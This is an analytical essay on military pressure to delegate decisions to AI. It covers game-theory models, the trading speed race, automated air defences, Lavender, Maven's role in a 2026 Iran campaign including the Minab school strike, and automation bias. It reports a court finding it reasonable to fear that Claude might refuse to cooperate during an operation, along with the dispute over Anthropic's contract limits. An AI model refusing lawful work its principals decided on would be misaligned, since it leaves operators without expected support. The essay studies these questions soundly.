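A commander who has 4 minutes to check a target may be less willing to use them if the enemy's software can strike without waiting for a person. Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, said in December 2023, "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene. Kendall had worried for years that a human operator might be too slow to survive against a fully computer-controlled threat, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Pilots testing an AI-controlled fighter told reporters they would not want to meet an adversary's AI aircraft unless the United States had its own, according to Fortune (2024).

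Kendall and the pilots were reasoning about what a rival might do, not describing a battle that had taken place. The test aircraft had flown only about two dozen dogfights under AI control, although some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show when such reasoning is sound.

### A game in which both sides delegate

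Suppose that two states, A and B, must each choose between keeping humans in their military decisions and delegating those decisions to machines. The table gives the payoff to A and then the payoff to B, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes. (The payoffs in this game and the ones that follow are illustrative.)

| | B keeps its humans | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its humans | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
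| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans in charge, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. Delegating is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept humans in charge. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep humans in charge would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

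A does not need intelligence about B in this game, because A's best choice is the same whether or not B delegates. But the payoff of 4 for a lone delegator is based on the assumptions that machines decide faster than people and about as well, and that the faster side wins. Those assumptions are reasonable for shooting down missiles but doubtful for planning a campaign.

### A game in which it depends on the rival

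Now suppose that machines sometimes attack the wrong target or misread a situation, and that these accidents cut the lone delegator's payoff from 4 to 2.5 while the other payoffs stay the same. If B keeps its humans, A should keep its own, because 3 is better than 2.5. If B delegates, A should still delegate, because 2 is better than 1. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both sides keep their humans and one where both delegate. In either case, a state that changed its choice alone would do worse.

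A's decision now depends on how likely it thinks B is to delegate. If p is that probability, A's expected payoffs are:

- keeping its humans: 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p
- delegating: 2.5(1 − p) + 2p = 2.5 − 0.5p

Delegating is better for A when 2.5 − 0.5p is greater than 3 − 2p, which is true when p, the probability that B delegates, is greater than one third. A could therefore delegate even if it thought B would probably keep its human decision-makers.

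The threshold equals c ÷ (c + a), where c is what A loses by delegating when B has not (3 − 2.5 = 0.5) and a is what A loses by not delegating when B has (2 − 1 = 1). A planner who considers defeat by a faster enemy catastrophic might score it at −10 instead of 1. That raises a to 12 and lowers the threshold to 4%, so even a small chance that B will delegate would give A reason to do so.

Leaders have reasoned like this before. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the other side as worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might similarly accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of it. By contrast, for the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk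 of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

The one-third threshold also questionably assumes that accidents hurt a state only when it delegates alone. If the same 1.5 points came off when both delegate, each would get 0.5. A would get 1 by keeping its humans against a delegating B, so it should keep them whatever B does. Lost squadrons might plausibly offset each other in part, since losing one to faulty software matters less if the enemy loses one too. But a false alarm that starts a war would harm both sides.

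The case for matching a rival therefore depends on how much harm accidents do and who suffers it. Hegseth is in effect making a claim about both when he judges slowness to be riskier than "imperfect alignment."

### When suspicion is enough

In the game with accidents, A can delegate because it expects B to, even if B has not yet done so. Suppose that A's analysts put the chance that B will delegate at 20%. A expects a payoff of 2.6 from keeping its humans and 2.4 from delegating, so it keeps them. Then one of B's generals publishes an article about machine-speed warfare, and the analysts raise their estimate to 40%. A now expects 2.2 from keeping its humans and 2.3 from delegating, so it delegates. B notices, revises its own estimate and delegates as well. A's analysts will conclude that they were right about B, although their own advice helped cause B to delegate.

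Such a mistake is hard to correct because autonomy is mostly software. Satellite images can show ships and launchers, but not how much the crews leave to the computer. Breaking Defense points out that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or numerous for people to handle. A Patriot launcher looks the same in a photograph whether or not it is in an automated mode. Even an inspector who saw the crew approve every shot could not be sure they wouldn't change the setting the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar problem with a treaty to halt AI development. They argue that without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

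A state also has a reason not to delegate first, because a crew can change the setting quickly. The state can build and test an automatic mode, leave it switched off, and turn it on if its rival delegates. Suppose A and B play the game with accidents ten times, and A keeps its humans in the first round, then copies B's previous move. If B does the same, both keep their humans throughout and A gets 30. If B delegates in every round, A gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 19.

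If A delegates from the start, it gets 20.5 against a B that copies and 20 against a B that always delegates. The copying plan is better for A unless it thinks B is more than about 90% likely to delegate from the start, compared with a threshold of one-third when they play only once. By waiting, A loses very little if B delegates and gains a great deal if B does not.

This result holds only if A notices that B has delegated and survives the first round. A surprise attack that destroyed most of A's fleet would leave A no chance to respond. So the fear that drives delegation should be strongest where one fast blow could decide a war, and much weaker where a force could lose an engagement and then adapt.

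### Fear in cyber conflict

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) applies this reasoning to attacks on computer networks, where one might expect machines to take over soonest. Lohn, a researcher at CSET, separates individual actions from the operations they belong to. Actions such as scanning a network or downloading malicious software already happen so quickly that AI can hardly speed them up, and some attackers have to work slowly to avoid detection. AI should save more time on slower technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing the software to exploit or repair them.

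Decisions about operations and strategy take much longer because people and bureaucracies have to weigh their consequences. Lohn expects this to continue as long as people want to keep control of the agents, human or machine, that act for them. Delegation would remove some of the delay, but he doubts that even a superhuman machine could remove all of it, because the people with a stake in a decision often have conflicting, unstated wishes that someone has to discover.

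Lohn thinks an organisation's boldness and willingness to delegate set the pace at this level, rather than the technology. A government might hand strategic decisions to AI because it fears that an adversary will gain an advantage by doing so first. He concludes that this fear may do more than advances in capability to bring AI into operational and strategic decisions.

Lohn reached this conclusion by reviewing other people's arguments about cyber conflict and considering how AI would affect each one. He calls his assessments preliminary, and he did not measure how any government decides. His argument is still useful because observers could test it. If he is right, governments will delegate more after alarming news about a rival, even when their own systems have not improved.

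### A speed race with measurements

Financial trading is the closest measured case of automated rivals racing for speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two investments that follow the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices should move together, but when the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date. A fast enough trader can then profit through arbitrage, buying in one market and selling in the other.

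A typical opportunity to profit from a price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 by 2011, because faster traders were closing the gaps sooner. The typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed, as Romero (2015) also reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Meanwhile, firms spent heavily on speed. One company built a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York to save a few milliseconds.

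Competition usually shrinks a profit, but here it only changed how fast a trader had to be to win it. The value of the opportunities depends on how often and how far prices jump, and very little on how fast the traders are. Exchanges handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so even a tiny lead wins.

Suppose five firms have equally fast computers and one of them has posted an outdated price. It tries to cancel its offer while the other four try to trade at the old price. Each firm has a one in five chance of arriving first, so the firm with the outdated price loses money four times out of five. If all five firms double their speed, the odds stay the same, but all five have paid for new equipment. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between A and B. Ordinary investors bear part of the cost, because firms that expect to lose such races offer everyone worse prices.

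The race for speed continued after 2011. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examined messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. These included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show who lost each race as well as who won. The paper found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. That figure is not directly comparable with the 7 milliseconds of 2011, which measured how long a price gap lasted in a different market.

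Firms had already automated this trading before the measurements began. A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, so nobody could have acted manually on a 97-millisecond opportunity. The trading data are therefore weak evidence about why firms first delegated, but they show that a race can continue long after both sides have removed people from it, with no lasting gain for the competitors as a group.

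Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the others would benefit only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before the auction, which is 0.1% of the time. If several traders saw the news in time, they would have to compete on price instead of speed.

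Budish and colleagues sent a 2013 version of the paper to the US futures regulator, with a letter saying that batch auctions would remove the incentive to write less robust code to gain speed. They also expected the auctions to make markets less prone to small versions of the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading helped cause a brief plunge in US share prices. Military software suppliers face a similar incentive if their customers reward speed more than reliability.

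Trading differs from war in several ways. An exchange can impose a pause on every trader at once, while states would have to agree on one and then either trust each other to observe it or verify that they do. Traders compete for a prize of known value and learn within moments whether they have won it, but a commander who strikes first may have hit a decoy. A trading firm can also lose thousands of races a day and stay in business, which gives it plenty of data for improving its software, whereas an army has few battles to learn from and may not survive a bad one.

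When two traders see the same price jump, they want to make the same trade, so speed alone decides who succeeds. Rival commanders may want quite different things after seeing the same event, and one of them may do better by waiting. Missile defence is much more like the trading race than campaign planning is, because the defender must act before a fixed deadline.

### Pressure inside one state

The games treat each state as a single player, but services, commands and companies within a state also compete with one another. Under the January 2026 strategy, the Department of War gave each military service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects that would follow the lead of the department's seven main ones. Officials report monthly on the progress of these projects. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy face a budget review.

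That review could discourage the comparisons that would show whether AI helps. RAND could study the effect of Link 16 only because some F-15s flew without it. A headquarters that practises working without AI also learns what it can still do if its network fails, but it may now have to justify the cost of the exercise.

These incentives can make delegation the best choice for a commander even when it is a bad choice for the state. Suppose that A is in the game with accidents and believes that B will almost certainly not delegate. State A should not delegate either. But a commander who automates part of the targeting process can report a shorter cycle time this month, whatever B does. An accident may never happen, or may happen after the commander has moved to another post.

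Faster adoption does not always mean more delegation, since a command could raise its usage figures by having AI write its routine reports. But Annett and Giordano interpret the department's adoption drive as "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority", not only a change of equipment. Adoption can shift that authority gradually if staff use a tool first for paperwork, then for intelligence summaries, and finally for recommendations.

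Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, object that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by the technology's reliability or performance. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, they connect this to an old American habit of equating new technology with security. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that a single laser-guided bomb could destroy a target. Government auditors found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

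Their criticism goes slightly too far, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". Still, user counts are likely to dominate, because an office can collect them within a week, while it may take a war to find out whether a system improves decisions. Hegseth also had reason to complain about delay. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Microsoft needed 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on the US government's secure cloud.

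Suppliers feel the pressure through their contracts. Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" to the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, which would stop suppliers from setting tighter limits than the law does. Anthropic had objected to unrestricted use of its AI, including in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. Anthropic sued, claiming unlawful retaliation, while the Pentagon pointed to its partnerships with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX.

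Some people who worry about losing control of AI still recommend using more of it in military command. "Superintelligence Strategy" is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier. It calls the careful integration of AI into command and control "increasingly essential" to military strength. It also warns that the human in the loop may reflexively click "accept, accept, accept" because events are moving too fast for real oversight.

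Hendrycks and colleagues suggest saving human attention for the decisions that matter most. People would explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks, but not every low-level engagement. This is sensible if commanders can tell in advance which attacks are escalatory. That is often difficult, as the Soviet officers who shot down a U-2 over Cuba showed in 1962. The same work describes how people could end up delegating more than they planned. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up, and they give up control through a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable because they save time or money.

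### Who wants to keep control?

Commanders also have strong reasons not to delegate. They are responsible for what their forces do, and a weapon that hits the wrong target can kill their own troops or ruin an operation. Helen Toner of CSET told the National Herald that commanders want to strike on a large scale but also to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and mistaken targets. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force. He expected AI to help identify targets, but wanted its operators to be confident that force would be used only where they intended. Other officials in his command described AI mainly as a way to reduce routine work.

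Earlier American leaders set firmer limits. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior US military officer, said the armed forces should keep "a very bright line" against tools that absolve people of the decision to inflict violence, as quoted in a presentation by the autonomous weapons analyst Scharre (2018). A year later Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense (2017) that the United States would not design weapons that decide what target to hit. Many people criticised the Pentagon's slow testing process as an obstacle to innovation, but Work defended it because it lets officials convince themselves that a machine will reliably do what they expect.

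Hegseth's strategy has since put that testing process under pressure. Bradley's remarks show that some senior officers still share that caution, but remarks at a conference do not bind anyone.

A ruling party's distrust of its officers could slow delegation to machines or speed it up. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and political officers share authority with military commanders to keep it loyal. A party that will not let generals act unsupervised might be even more reluctant to let software do so, particularly if nobody can fully explain the software's decisions. But party leaders might also see software as more obedient than an ambitious general and use it to bypass officers they do not trust. Kania found that Chinese strategists expected people to keep the ultimate authority to decide, which fits a preference for control but does not show how the PLA would behave in a war.

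These counter-pressures also affect the rival's choice. If American planners believe that Chinese commanders and party leaders are reluctant to give up control, they should lower their estimate of the chance that China will delegate, and the same is true in reverse. In the game with accidents, lowering that estimate from 40% to 20% changes the best choice. Planners who hear only the rival strategists most enthusiastic about delegation will tend to overestimate the chance that the rival will delegate.

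### Does doctrine cause delegation or justify it?

Some of the pressure to delegate would exist even if nobody believed that the faster side wins. Kendall has given reasons that don't depend on a rival's speed and would hold even if a machine took as long as a person. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when machines can do a job better than people, they will do it, as in "the whole history of automation". In Air Force Times' *'Let the AI do it'*, he applies this to deciding whom to kill, provided that people can be confident the AI does it better.

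Cost and numbers are another reason to delegate. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of autonomous systems within two years. Brookings (2025) explains that the systems were to be "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. To illustrate the staffing problem, if 1,000 drones each need their own pilot around the clock, in three shifts, the force needs 3,000 pilots. If software lets one person supervise 20 drones, it needs 150 supervisors. An army short of recruits would find that attractive even against a slow enemy.

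Husain and Allen noted that jamming is also a reason to put control on board a drone. But armies can counter jamming without delegating. Both armies in Ukraine have flown drones that a pilot controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

The kinds of systems to which militaries delegate decisions give some indication of why they do it. Navies and armies gave air-defence systems automatic modes decades before Husain and Allen wrote about hyperwar, because crews could not handle fast or numerous missiles by hand. The need for speed in those cases came from the missiles, not from a general doctrine. Explanations based on cost, manpower and jamming fit cheap drones better than speed does. Neither kind of explanation fits office software, which mostly continues the ordinary automation of paperwork.

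Doctrine probably affects delegation most in headquarters. Staffs there usually have more than a few seconds to decide, work with people they already employ, and do not lose a link to a weapon when they stop to think. If they delegate planning or target selection anyway, it is more likely because someone has told them to shorten their decision cycle or because they fear that a rival has shortened its own. Doctrine can also affect weapons by determining which projects get money and which objections sound reasonable. Mosaic warfare, for example, relies on many small units that need software to manage them.

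The cause also affects how a rival should respond. Suppose B's drones begin to attack without any link to a pilot. If A assumes that B is pursuing speed everywhere, it may conclude that B's headquarters will soon delegate too, and automate its own headquarters in response. If B was only trying to overcome jamming, the drones are almost no evidence of how its generals make decisions. A may need better defences against drones, but it has no new reason to hand its campaign planning to a machine.

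## What have militaries handed to machines to save time, and what is human approval still worth?

### Defences that fire by themselves

On the Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, one radar looks for approaching objects and another tracks them. A computer compares each object's speed and course with preset criteria. If the object meets them and the crew has switched the gun to automatic, the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The tracking radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them. The crew can stop the gun, so they are formally "on the loop", but if a sailor takes three seconds to notice a mistake, the gun may already have fired up to 225 rounds.

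Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, allows different degrees of human control. In *Army of None* (2018), the autonomous weapons analyst Paul Scharre describes how crews write "doctrine statements", rules about which tracked objects the computer may engage and how. A captain can require a person to start every engagement, or can let the computer fire at anything that fits the rules unless someone intervenes.

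Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that these systems make their own decisions, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Their software is also simple by current standards. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, notes that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards, which is much harder with software that has learned its rules from data.

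During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. A British board of inquiry later traced the Tornado error and found that the Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, partly because its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The plane's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

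A person approved the mistaken shot at the Tornado, but not the one at the F/A-18. According to Scharre, the battery in the F/A-18 case was in automatic mode when its crew readied the launchers against what looked like a ballistic missile, and the system fired.

Both batteries were watching for missiles, which were rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the war and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, an error rate chosen for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it was right about 99.99% of friendly flights. A crew that has learned to trust a very accurate system may not realise how often its alarms are wrong.

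People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, because they took it for a fighter descending to attack. Their Aegis system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A weapon is exempt from this review if an operator supervises it, it protects a crewed ship, vehicle or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and it does not select people as targets. The exemption therefore covers attacks that leave too little time for a decision or require too many at once. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment.

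### A list of 37,000 people

Defenders have to respond to an incoming missile before it hits, but the Israeli military mostly chose its own deadlines for attacks in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham a program called Lavender that marked people as targets. Abraham published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. The officers said Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

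According to these officers, the army checked a sample of the results, found them about 90% accurate and then allowed the list to be used widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the person was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so this would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 10% of 37,000 entries were wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

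Abraham also quoted *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that he said was written by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book calls people a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is only a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both accounts include human approval, but they differ on whether the person examined anything before approving. If not, the decision was effectively delegated to the machine, even though a human formally made it. Abraham's sources were anonymous and no outsider has audited the system, but six insiders gave similar accounts, which is substantial evidence that at least some reviews were perfunctory.

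If the officers are right, the number of targets explains the 20-second reviews better than any race against Hamas does. At an hour per name, 100 reviewers working ten hours a day could have examined all 37,000 names in 37 days. Some militants would have kept fighting in the meantime, which is a real military disadvantage, but one that commanders would have had time to weigh, unlike a ship's crew with four seconds to respond to an attack.

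### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, jamming has been a bigger reason than decision speed for handing control to software. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio. The link tends to fail near the target, where the jamming is strongest and the drone is low, so developers have added what Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting". The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the signal drops.

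Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army that needed five to ten drones per hit would then need one or two. The pilot still chooses the target, so the drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile. But if the drone loses its lock and finds a similar-looking vehicle nearby, the software has in effect chosen a new target.

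Ukrainian developers have been less keen to let software find targets from the start. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. By his account, human operators are slower but find more, so they remain useful even apart from legal or ethical concerns.

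Militaries delegate more to an older weapon, the Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990. It circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects, without an operator choosing which one. A human decides where and when to launch it and is out of the loop after that. This works because the drone can identify a radar by its signal, whereas a lorry carrying soldiers can look much like one carrying refugees.

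### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not look through all the video its drones were collecting, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The resulting Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 sources of data, suggests targets and matches weapons to them. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

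US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on Maven when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Manson (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that Anthropic's Claude was one of the language models in the system, and that people familiar with the operations called it central to them. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times reported that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, an officer could receive a target and the argument for its legality from the same software, and a factual error in one would tend to appear in the other.

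Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, instead credited a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He said in a sworn statement in June that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he attributed that efficiency to Grok. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, explains that Stanley was supporting xAI against a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centre. He therefore had a reason to emphasise Grok. Both accounts could be partly true, since Maven can run several models.

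The strike numbers are firmer. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data cited in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). That averages about 342 strikes a day, and CSIS put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500. No one had to approve a target every 86 seconds to reach 1,000 in a day, because planners had prepared the first day's list beforehand and several officers can review targets at once.

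American officials have consistently said that humans make the decisions. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Centcom's spokesman told Manson that AI screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verifying it. There is no public evidence that software ordered a strike in Iran by itself. However, Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI.

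Anthropic was trying to limit what the Pentagon could delegate to Claude. It asked for two exceptions in its contract, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, 2026). It did not object to lethal operations in general. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California overturned one designation as unconstitutional retaliation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked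 the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to Anthropic's request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). On 20 November Emil Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier rule out the use of Claude to fire weapons, but it does not show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way.

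### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Iranian state media put the total at 168 or more). The Pentagon has not published its investigation. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account, based on anonymous interviews with officials involved in the investigation.

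The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Staff fed the old entry into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

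Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Each side could therefore believe the other was responsible for checking the age of the data.

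Nobody on Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site either. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one. If each review took ten minutes, ten people could review 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would need 167. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning, so even a full team might not have seen the school. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

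These findings do not show that AI chose the school independently, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) also stresses. They also do not show that Maven malfunctioned or that a language model ranked this target. Former officials have blamed "humans — not AI", pointing to the out-of-date records. The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA relied on outdated maps and databases, none of the later reviews caught the mistake, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

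The people who maintained the database were not the only ones to blame. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the officials said that this order left less time to finalise targets. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes in Maven. The belief that the faster side wins did influence targeting here, because the plan aimed for surprise and a large first salvo. But the school was a fixed building and the United States chose the date, so planners faced nothing like the Gravely's deadline. They could have spent another day checking the school, or left doubtful sites for the second day.

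A separate United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. That conclusion would be the same whether or not the staff had used AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) notes that the mission's report is not binding. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

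### What can an approver catch?

Human approval prevents mistakes only if the approver can recognise them. If N is the number of targets that software recommends, p the share that are wrong, and d the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, then:

wrong strikes = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a staff reviews 100 targets for 20 minutes each. Five are wrong and the reviewers catch four, so one wrong strike goes ahead. Better software then halves the error rate to 2.5% but produces 1,000 targets. The same staff now has two minutes for each and catches only a fifth of the errors. Twenty wrong strikes go ahead. The share of strikes that are wrong has doubled from about 1% to about 2%, even though the software has improved and a person has still approved every target. (The figures are illustrative.)

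More time does not raise d if the reviewer can check only the database the software used. At Minab, a recent satellite photograph or the school's website would have helped a reviewer more than another hour with the old database entry.

Psychologists have long known about both halves of this problem. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, even though their other instruments showed that it was. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to warn them made an error similar to the first kind, treating the software's silence as a sign that all was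 well.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most cases, they then received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Participants were given varying descriptions of how thoroughly the adviser had been trained or tested. Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people gave up their own judgment and whether it mattered who was advising them.

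People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and trust in AI also made a difference. If the result carries over to armed forces, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to over-trust software than no course would.

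The finding may not carry over to military officers. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures on a screen, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting. Officers know more about aircraft and bear responsibility for mistakes, but they are also more tired and more hurried. Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Paul Lushenko of how AI affects strategic-level decisions in the US military. That study concerns the right profession, but strategic decisions are slower than approving targets. An experiment with officers who approve targets, varying both the time allowed and the number of targets, would be much better evidence.

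Training and rules can change how people treat the same kind of automation. Kahn and two colleagues at CSET compared Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). They concluded that the Army built its practices around trusting Patriot's automation, while the Navy expected Aegis crews to keep closer control and understand the system's settings. The Navy's approach has also failed, as it did aboard the Vincennes.

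At a hearing on 16 September 2026, critics told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot write legislation, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments and the accounts of Minab support this general point, but they do not show how much time a review needs or which reviews have failed. The Pentagon holds most of the records that would show this.

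Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, accepts that a human in the loop can create false security, but she would rather test systems thoroughly and train their users than require human involvement in everything. She points out that pilots launching from American carriers keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. However, the Navy can repeat a catapult launch thousands of times and score each one immediately, which isn't possible with a target list for a new war. Testing may also fall behind. Kane and Chaudhry note that in May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

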